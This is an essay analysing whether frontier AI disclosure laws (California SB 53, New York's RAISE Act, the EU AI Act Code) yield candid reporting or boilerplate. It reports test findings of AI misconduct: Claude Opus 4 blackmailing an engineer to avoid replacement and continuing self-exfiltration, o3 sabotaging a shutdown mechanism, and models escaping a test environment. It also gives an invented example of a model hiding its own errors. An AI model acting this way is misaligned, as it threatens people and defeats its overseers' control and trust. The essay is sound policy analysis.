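# Does Mandatory Frontier AI Transparency Produce Candor or Boilerplate?

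## How can a candid AI disclosure be told from boilerplate?

Mandatory frontier AI transparency is regulation that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to publish or file information about the dangers of those models and what the developers do to reduce them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The larger companies were already voluntarily publishing much of what these laws require in their safety frameworks and system cards.

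Supporters of the laws expect candor, with companies publishing specific, checkable findings, including unfavorable ones. Skeptics expect boilerplate, meaning text so general that another company could publish it unchanged. Deciding which group is right requires a way to tell candor from boilerplate in the published text.

### Two voluntary documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing plan for severe risks. The developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous (such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon), commits to testing for them, and sets out what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them. Twelve companies had done so by December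 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and only eight gave conditions for halting development.

A system card is the developer's own report on a single release, covering the model's tests, behavior and safeguards. It descends from the model card, a documentation format that researchers first proposed in 2018 (*Blueprints of Trust*, 2025). The original guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose models (*EvalCards*, 2025), and developers have since improvised. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. Developers also keep discretion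 over what they disclose. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to releasing test results, but these "may be redacted or summarized where necessary".

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, giving IBM 95 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, from which Wan and colleagues infer that big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report requested by California's governor, had already drawn on the index's 2024 edition, in which developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about mitigations.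 In finding (l) of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry practice, but said that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and called for mandatory, standardized reporting.

### The cost of going first

When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that reports a bad finding while its rivals stay silent can look like the only one with a dangerous model. The resulting loss of reputation, customers or legal safety is the first-mover penalty. Anthropic met a version of it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes tests in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It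 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic added that the scenario was designed to leave only blackmail or acceptance, and that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading emails, when they were available. Headlines led with the blackmail, as in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, described a social media backlash in which some people argued that the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. She thought it likely that other companies would become less forthcoming to avoid the same treatment. Some already disclosed less. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after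 the model. Within days of the Claude release, Palisade Research, an outside testing firm, reported that OpenAI's o3 had also misbehaved, sabotaging a mechanism meant to shut it down. Goldman reported anger and distrust but no lost sales, so the episode is good evidence that the penalty exists but tells us little about its size.

### Two predictions that could fail

A duty that binds every large developer might remove this penalty, because none of them could stay silent. Bommasani and colleagues argue that once companies disclose their safety measures and somebody verifies them, departures from good practice become visible and draw scrutiny, which produces a "race to the top". A skeptic would reply that a company required to disclose will do so with as little effort and risk to itself as it can. Bommasani and colleagues note a related worry called "transparency washing", the pursuit of transparency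 without substantive change.

Both sides expect more documents, so counting documents settles nothing. The predictions have to concern what particular companies write.

If the candor view is right, developers that used to disclose little will start publishing specific findings against their own interest within a few model releases of the duty taking effect, and developers that already published such findings will continue. The prediction fails if the first group meets the duty with general text or the second group cuts back on what it discloses.

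If the boilerplate view is right, all covered companies will converge on the legal minimum for disclosure. Companies that used to disclose little will add compliant but empty passages, and early disclosers will drop or blur bad findings that the law does not strictly require. That prediction fails if companies keep publishing adverse, checkable results beyond that minimum, especially if companies that never published such results before start to do so.

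The least open companies could disclose more while the most open disclose less. An average score would hide both changes, so companies have to be compared individually. The comparison also needs a baseline. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the transparency index, the average score fell from 58 to 40; Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Wan and colleagues had changed the indicators between editions, so part of the drop may reflect stricter criteria. Still, if voluntary openness was already declining, a company that held steady after January 2026 may have done better than it would have without the law.

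### Five tests of a disclosure

The tests below work best on single claims, because one document can be candid on one page and empty on the next.

The first sign of a candid disclosure is specificity: it names the test, gives a number and identifies the version of the model. Anthropic's 84% figure for blackmail meets this standard. In the next sentence, Anthropic writes that previous models blackmail "in a noticeable fraction of episodes" but gives no figure, so readers cannot tell how much worse the new model is. The version matters because developers test many snapshots, copies of the model saved during training, before they release one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4, and Anthropic stated plainly that it had no results on those tests for the final model.

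Another test is whether a disclosure hurts the developer's interests. Apollo advised against deploying that snapshot, even inside the company, and Anthropic published the advice. But admitting a fault that has since been fixed does less damage, and can even make the developer look diligent. Anthropic believed it had largely dealt with the behavior Apollo saw. Elsewhere in the card, it made the more damaging admission that once the model believed it had begun to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic had added countermeasures so late in training that this behavior was "still largely present in the final model".

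A third test is to replace the company's name with a rival's and see whether the sentence is still true. Researchers who study company filings do something similar with software that measures how closely texts resemble each other. The content should be specific to the company, and surface variety should count for little. The hundreds of section names that Mamirov and colleagues found make documents look different without making any of them more informative.

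Comparing a disclosure with its previous edition can reveal missing results and changed commitments that a reader of one document would not see. AI21 Labs, one of the index's top scorers, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 and none in 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether the developers' own accounts of each revision told readers what had changed. By a strict standard, which requires the account to convey both which commitment changed and in which direction, 64% of material changes went unannounced. By a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general class of commitment, 30% did. The difference consists of changes that developers half announced. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and by the strict standard developers left 70%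 of weakenings unannounced, against 52% of strengthenings. The study is a single-author preprint, and a language model did much of the coding with no second person coding independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The dated changelog at the front of the Opus 4 card is a better example of how to record changes between editions. In it, Anthropic notes that it had published wrong numbers for one coding evaluation and has corrected them.

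The last test is whether an outsider could check the claim, which is often impossible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathers 101,843 results on 5,816 models into one record, was motivated by the problem that readers cannot reliably compare results across sources, spot what a report omits or trace a claim to its evidence. Wan and colleagues likewise found that developers run many evaluations but seldom give enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Claims about models that a company uses only internally are harder still to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of these models if nobody outside can check, but considers the incentive to mislead weak because regulators can use published statements if they later prove false. That argument holds only to the extent that the truth can come out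 some other way. Some claims are therefore easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a released model can try to reproduce a published test on it, but for an unreleased snapshot, readers depend on a named evaluator such as Apollo to confirm or dispute the developer's account.

### One result, written three ways

Suppose that a company tests its new model, K-2, on 400 simulated bookkeeping tasks, and that in 48 of them the model alters the records to hide its own mistake. Its predecessor, K-1, did so in 16. The test, the models and the numbers are invented. A candid statement might run:

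> In our Ledger test (400 simulated bookkeeping tasks), the release version of K-2 altered records to hide its own error in 48 runs, or 12%. K-1 did so in 4%. Additional training did not lower K-2's rate. We have published the tasks and the scoring code.

A vague statement of the same result, true in every word:

> We tested K-2 for deceptive behavior in realistic office tasks. In the large majority of cases the model reported its work accurately, and we continue to improve its honesty.

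And boilerplate:

> We take safety seriously and evaluate our models rigorously before release, in line with industry best practice.

| Version | Specific? | Against the company's interest? | Useless to a rival? | Shows change since the last edition? | Checkable by an outsider? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 4% to 12% | Yes, with the published tasks |
| Vague | Partly: a model, but no named test or number | No | No, apart from the model's name | No | Barely |
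| Boilerplate | No | No | No | No | No |

The vague version is the one to worry about, because it reports a real test and says nothing false, yet a hurried reader would take it for good news. The words "large majority" were just as true of K-1, and would still be true if the next model hid its mistakes in a quarter of all runs, so readers can't tell from them that there has been a threefold deterioration.

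Security can justify a lower score. A company that withheld the tasks because they would help an attacker, and said so, would do worse on checkability but no worse on the other four tests. The tests also don't measure importance. A precise, reproducible admission of a trivial fault would score as well as the Ledger result, so someone still has to judge whether the finding matters.

### Long reports and bad news

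Length is a poor proxy for candor. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *System Card* (2025) that the Opus 4 card was nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but still opened with "the expected vague description of the training data". The passage describes a proprietary mix of public web data, data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and data Anthropic generated itself. Many rivals could say most of this about their own models. The blackmail figure appears twenty pages later in the same document.

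A count of bad findings also misleads. If one card contains more of them than the last, the developer may have become more honest, but it may also have built a worse model or simply looked harder. The Opus 4 card shows signs of both a wider search and a change in the model. Anthropic ran a broad alignment assessment (a search for deception, hidden goals and similar faults) for the first time on this model, so many of the alarming results had no counterpart in earlier cards. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4 took the opportunity to blackmail more often than its predecessors, which suggests that the model itself had changed. Running an unchanged test on successive models helps isolate such a change. Honesty is harder to isolate, and the best evidence comes from faults that outsiders discover, because if the developer had tested for the same fault before release, its card should already contain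 the result.

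## What do the frontier AI laws require developers to disclose?

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties most relevant to candor apply only to large frontier developers.

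They also concern only catastrophic risks. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

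Many troubling test results fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition lists extortion, but a model blackmailing one engineer, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's test, falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 largely lets the developer decide whether to report such a result as an early sign of a model escaping control or leave it out as irrelevant to catastrophic risk.

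### Ten topics for a framework

The publication duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. Every large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
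3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against tampering and unauthorized transfer
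8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

A developer must cover all ten topics but decides how precisely to write about each. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the nearly final bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the text "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. On the committee's reading, a company that never hires outside evaluators could satisfy the fifth topic by saying so.

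A company could describe its approach to thresholds by writing that it "sets thresholds in consultation with experts and reviews them regularly". It could also write that a model crosses its biological threshold once novices using the model complete a named laboratory task twice as often as novices using a search engine. Both sentences describe an approach, but only the second is specific enough for an outsider to say later that the company ignored its own threshold.

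Even so, the list of ten required topics should make some frameworks more complete. Some of the voluntary frameworks set no thresholds for dangerous abilities, and large developers now have to address them in some way. The list doesn't include conditions for halting development, so a framework can still omit those.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This clause is the most likely to reduce the silent revisions that Zhu found. But the act doesn't define "material" or require a list of changes. A company could justify a revision in general terms ("to reflect our growing experience") and leave readers to compare the two versions line by line.

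### Seven facts and four summaries

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain seven items, most of which a company would willingly include in an advertisement: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

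Large developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps taken to fulfill the framework for the model. The summary of results is the only part of the public documents where SB 53 requires findings about what a particular model can do, so it is the best place to look for a difference between candor and boilerplate.

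The act does not define "summary". It does not require the developer to name its tests, give scores, identify which snapshot of the model it tested or compare the model with its predecessor. The summaries cover only assessments made under the framework, so if the framework provides for few tests, there will be few results to summarize.

Developers also have some control over when a report is due. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report, however capable it is. The sixth framework topic lets each developer explain how it determines that a modification is substantial. A company that improves a model in many small steps might argue that no single step required a new report.

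Under one clause, a developer can comply by publishing the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card. This spares companies from writing the same thing twice, but it also means that a 200-page card may contain only a few sentences that the law requires. A reader who finds an alarming test result in a 2026 card usually can't tell whether the developer published it because of the law or out of habit.

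Under the other clause, a developer "is encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The Legislature thus knowingly required less disclosure than the most open companies were already providing. One of those companies could cut its system card to the seven facts and four summaries without violating SB 53, unless it had promised more in its own framework.

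### Redactions and fines

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule is fairly demanding, because a reader who sees that a company removed a passage about biological tests to protect public safety at least knows that the passage exists.

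Developers can leave things out more easily by summarizing than by redacting. If a developer ran twelve tests and its summary mentions only the four with reassuring results, it has not redacted anything, so the duty to explain redactions does not apply. The ban on materially false or misleading statements might still apply to the summary.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the state's public records law does not apply to them.

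A large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The same maximum applies when a developer fails to follow its own framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep its commitments vague. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the leading companies. Smaller frontier developers must publish the seven basic items but face no fine under this clause if they don't.

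### What lawmakers took out

An earlier version of SB 53 would have revealed more about developers. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September 2025, lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, simplified the disclosure requirements and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, three other business associations opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last changes.

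The cut most relevant to this report removed a requirement that developers publicly disclose their risk assessments for models used only inside the company. In the final version, only the state receives summaries of these assessments. The committee noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment and that transparency reports cover only released models.

Confidentiality may make internal-use assessments more candid, because a developer writing only to a state office doesn't have to worry about press coverage. It also protects detailed accounts of an unreleased model's hacking ability, which could help an attacker. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so the claims in these assessments are the ones that most need independent checking. The office can read the assessments, but the act does not require it to check them, and the annual report it must produce from 2027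 covers critical safety incidents, not internal-use assessments.

SB 53 also gives the state less access than its predecessor would have. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given redacted records to the public and the attorney general and let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 requires developers to retain the unredacted text but does not give the attorney general a matching right to request it.

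### New York's near copy, and Illinois

New York first passed a stricter law than California's, then amended it to match California's more closely. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment defined large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computing power. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation (down from $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (down from $30 million), as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

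California and New York require almost identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Morrison Foerster describes them as identical. The ten topics, seven facts and four summaries are the same, as are the redaction rules. But New York's amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description. New York also left out the clause that encourages better practice without requiring it. The effect of these small differences in wording depends on who interprets them.

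New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services, can adopt rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. It could define "in detail" or specify what a summary of results must contain without a new statute. California has no equivalent office. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, and its Office of Emergency Services' rulemaking power concerns federal substitutes for incident reporting.

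A new center at Binghamton University will review companies' safety frameworks with DIGIT, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it is not yet known whether these bodies will press companies for detail.

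New York also requires confidential summaries of internal-use assessments. Developers must file them every three months unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule, whereas California lets developers set their own reasonable schedule. The National Law Review gives the current deadline as 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. Large developers in New York must also file a separate disclosure statement, with a fine of $1,000 for each day it is missing. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but no safety information. The state will use it to publish a list of the developers that have filed.

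Illinois' SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent compliance audits. It takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers, so large developers will face the New York and Illinois duties at the same time.

### Europe's longer report and smaller audience

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but does not require the developer to publish the results. Article 53 does require the developer to publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

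The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way, but it has not promised to write the documents that the Code describes.

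The Transparency chapter mostly concerns technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and for businesses that build on a model. The important safety disclosures are in the Safety and Security chapter, whose signatories agree to give the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. In it, a developer must:

- describe the model, including its capabilities, its behavioral tendencies and how the developer trained it
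- justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- explain how it decided to proceed
- provide the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each
- supply available reports from outside evaluators

The developer cannot redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, although a developer acting in good faith can deliver an interim report then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

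SB 53 has no counterpart to the requirement that developers give the conditions under which their justification would fail. For instance, a developer that argues its model is safe because it cannot complete long hacking tasks has to say that the argument would fail if better software tools let the model do so. The regulator can check months later whether such a condition has been met, and a developer cannot easily satisfy the requirement with boilerplate.

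The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The published Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and mitigations. Developers can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. California's duty to publish has no such exceptions, so it is stricter about whether a public document must exist.

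The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. Developers can be fined for breaching the Act, which includes giving incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, but departing from the Code is not in itself an offense. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

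The duties of a large developer compare as follows:

| What the developer discloses | To whom | How specific it must be | When | Maximum sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 framework | Public | Ten topics, with no set level of detail | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 transparency report | Public | Seven facts and four summaries | At or before deployment | $1 million per violation |
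| SB 53 internal-use assessments | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Summary | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE framework and transparency report | Public | As in California, but the framework must be "in detail"; DIGIT can add requirements | As in California, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
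| RAISE internal-use assessments | DIGIT, in confidence | Summary | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees otherwise | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | Detailed justification, all relevant results, five or more samples per evaluation | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breach of the AI Act |
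| EU published summary | Public | High-level description of results and mitigations | Where necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breach of the AI Act |

### The thinnest report for K-2

Take K-2 again, the invented model that hid its own mistakes in 12% of bookkeeping tasks, up from 4% for its predecessor. Suppose that its maker is a large frontier developer whose framework sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. The thinnest transparency report that SB 53 appears to allow might look like this:

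> - **Website and contact:** our home page, which has a contact form
> - **Release date:** 1 December 2026
> - **Languages and output:** English and Spanish; text
> - **Intended uses:** general office work
> - **Restrictions:** users must follow our usage policy
> - **Risk assessments:** we assessed K-2 for the catastrophic risks covered by our framework
> - **Results:** K-2 did not cross any of the framework's thresholds
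> - **Third-party evaluators:** none took part
> - **Other steps:** our safety committee reviewed the assessments and approved the release

All seven facts and all four summaries are there. The line about third-party evaluators is the most candid, because it is specific and does not make the company look good. The line about results is the weakest. Any rival whose model stayed below its own thresholds could publish it after changing the name, and it would read the same whether K-2 was far below a threshold or just under it.

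The disclosure omits the bookkeeping result. The company could say that hiding an accounting error is not a catastrophic risk, or that it had considered the result under its threshold for escape from control and found that K-2 fell short. In the second case, the disclosure covers the rise from 4% to 12% only with the words "did not cross". The attorney general could object that a single sentence states a conclusion and does not summarize the assessments and their results. That argument seems reasonable, but the text of the act gives a court little guidance on how much more the company had to disclose.

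If the company has also signed the Safety and Security chapter, it must give the AI Office a very different account of K-2. The Code requires every signatory to assess loss of control as a systemic risk, and a model that conceals its errors from its supervisors is plainly relevant to that risk. In its Model Report, the company would have to give the 12% result, explain why it still considers the risk acceptable, and state what would change its mind. It would also have to include at least five randomly chosen runs from the test.

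Five runs are too few to check the rate. If 48 of the 400 runs contain altered records, a random sample of five has only a 47% chance of including any of them. The five runs do let an official see what the test involved, and whether the tasks were realistic or the scoring generous. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must also supply any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

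The developer could again leave most of this out of the published summary. Its high-level description of the results might be that K-2 "remained within acceptable risk levels", followed by a sentence about monitoring, and European citizens would then know hardly more than Californians.

The two regimes together make a thin public report easier to interpret. A company that sells K-2 in both places has already written a detailed account for EU regulators, so it can't cite the cost of preparing one. If it still publishes only nine lines in California, it has chosen to withhold the rest. Security concerns could justify withholding details of weapons tests, for example, but hardly those of a bookkeeping test.

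### Raising the minimum

New York could rule out the nine-line report fairly quickly through DIGIT's rules. California would need new legislation, and some is under discussion. Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 that set experts to work on proposals including independent verification of frameworks and transparency reports, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The experts' November recommendations include state standards for safety, security and transparency, and a requirement that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

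New York lawmakers have proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0". PYMNTS' *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill would also require quarterly reports on research done by AI and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings. It would cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

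Daily fines would make it expensive to file late or not at all, and certification would give one executive a personal reason to check that a filing is true. Neither would do much to improve the K-2 report, because it was filed on time and contains no false statements. A transparency standard that required developers to name each test and give its result would do much more to improve it.

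## Does a common rule remove the cost of disclosing bad news first?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented it as a way to hold every large developer to promises that some had already made. His office said in a California State Senate press release that the bill turned voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Anthropic used the same phrase when it endorsed the bill in September 2025. It warned that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and said that a law would let them compete while still being open about dangerous capabilities.

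Spelled out, the argument has four premises, and a common rule fully protects a candid developer only if all of them hold:

1. Publishing bad findings costs a developer something.
2. Much of that cost comes from comparison with silent rivals, so it shrinks when the rivals publish too.
3. The rule makes rivals publish findings of a similar kind, and not merely a document.
4. The rule covers every rival to which customers might turn, and breaking it costs more than obeying it.

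The backlash against Claude Opus 4 supports the first premise but doesn't show how much of the cost comes from comparison with other developers. A business that reads about the blackmail result and buys from a competitor would have less reason to switch if the competitor had reported the same thing. But a business that decides not to use AI agents at all won't buy from any developer, whatever the others publish.

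A common rule also cannot protect a developer whose model is worse. Suppose K-2, the invented model that hid its mistakes in 12% of bookkeeping tasks, has a rival that hid them in 2% on the same test, and both developers must publish their results. Some customers will leave K-2, and they should. The rule removes the penalty for being honest about a fault that every developer's model shares, but the developer with the worst result still has a strong reason to report it vaguely.

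Anthropic recognized that the bill might not produce comparable findings, and said in its endorsement that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had disliked the precise tests in the vetoed SB 1047 because he expected them to go out of date quickly, KQED reported. These positions are hard to combine because readers can compare developers most easily when all of them run the same test, and a test written into law is the kind that goes out of date. A rule could instead let developers choose their tests but require them to name each one and give the result. The reports would then be more specific but only partly comparable.

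### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI came to support the law later. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), a letter to Governor Newsom from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat developers as already compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter does not name SB 53, but OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Because the Code requires so little publication, Lehane's proposal would have let a company satisfy California's requirements without publishing anything there.

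By July 2026, the company's tone had changed. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for moving toward a common baseline, which he said included public disclosure of risk assessments and their results. He also warned that additional state provisions risked "policy creep". On 21 August, a month after learning that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, was for mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

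The August proposals would raise the minimum requirements for security, but SB 53 would still require only a thin summary of test results. Requiring more detail about tests, as Anthropic has requested, would do more to encourage candor.

OpenAI's change of position also drew the objection that strict rules protect incumbents. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra expense could become a "moat" around established developers, because newer ones would have to pay for staff, technology and review committees that slow their work. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura still accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. Lehane answered that frontier requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to startups.

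The objection is stronger for monitoring than for disclosure. A monitoring team that costs $50 million a year (an invented figure) would take a tenth of the revenue of a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but only a thousandth of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. Publishing the result of a test that a company has already run costs little money, though it may damage the company's reputation. A selfish motive doesn't refute the level-floor argument either, since that argument implies that companies already bearing the burden of disclosure will want their rivals to bear it too.

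The usual remedy for the incumbency problem is to exempt smaller companies, but an exempt company can stay silent while its larger rivals publish bad news. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its most demanding duties, and Amodei welcomed the distinction, saying that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". If lawmakers widen the exemption to help small developers, the companies still covered will face more rivals that can stay silent.

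### Why silence should defeat itself

In 1981, two economists published arguments implying that a disclosure law is unnecessary under the right conditions. Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling boxes that hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The seller knows the number in each box and cannot lie about it, but he may say as little as he likes.

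If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that each statement allows, so the seller does best to give the exact number. With many sellers, the best speak up to distinguish themselves from the average, then the next best do the same, and so on until only the worst are silent. Economists call this unraveling.

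Companies would give up boilerplate if they faced such buyers. If buyers read that K-2 "did not cross any of the framework's thresholds", they would assume that it had stopped just short of one. If they read that it reported its work accurately "in the large majority of cases", they would assume the smallest majority that anyone could call large, so the company would do better to publish the 12%.

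Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld information is very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

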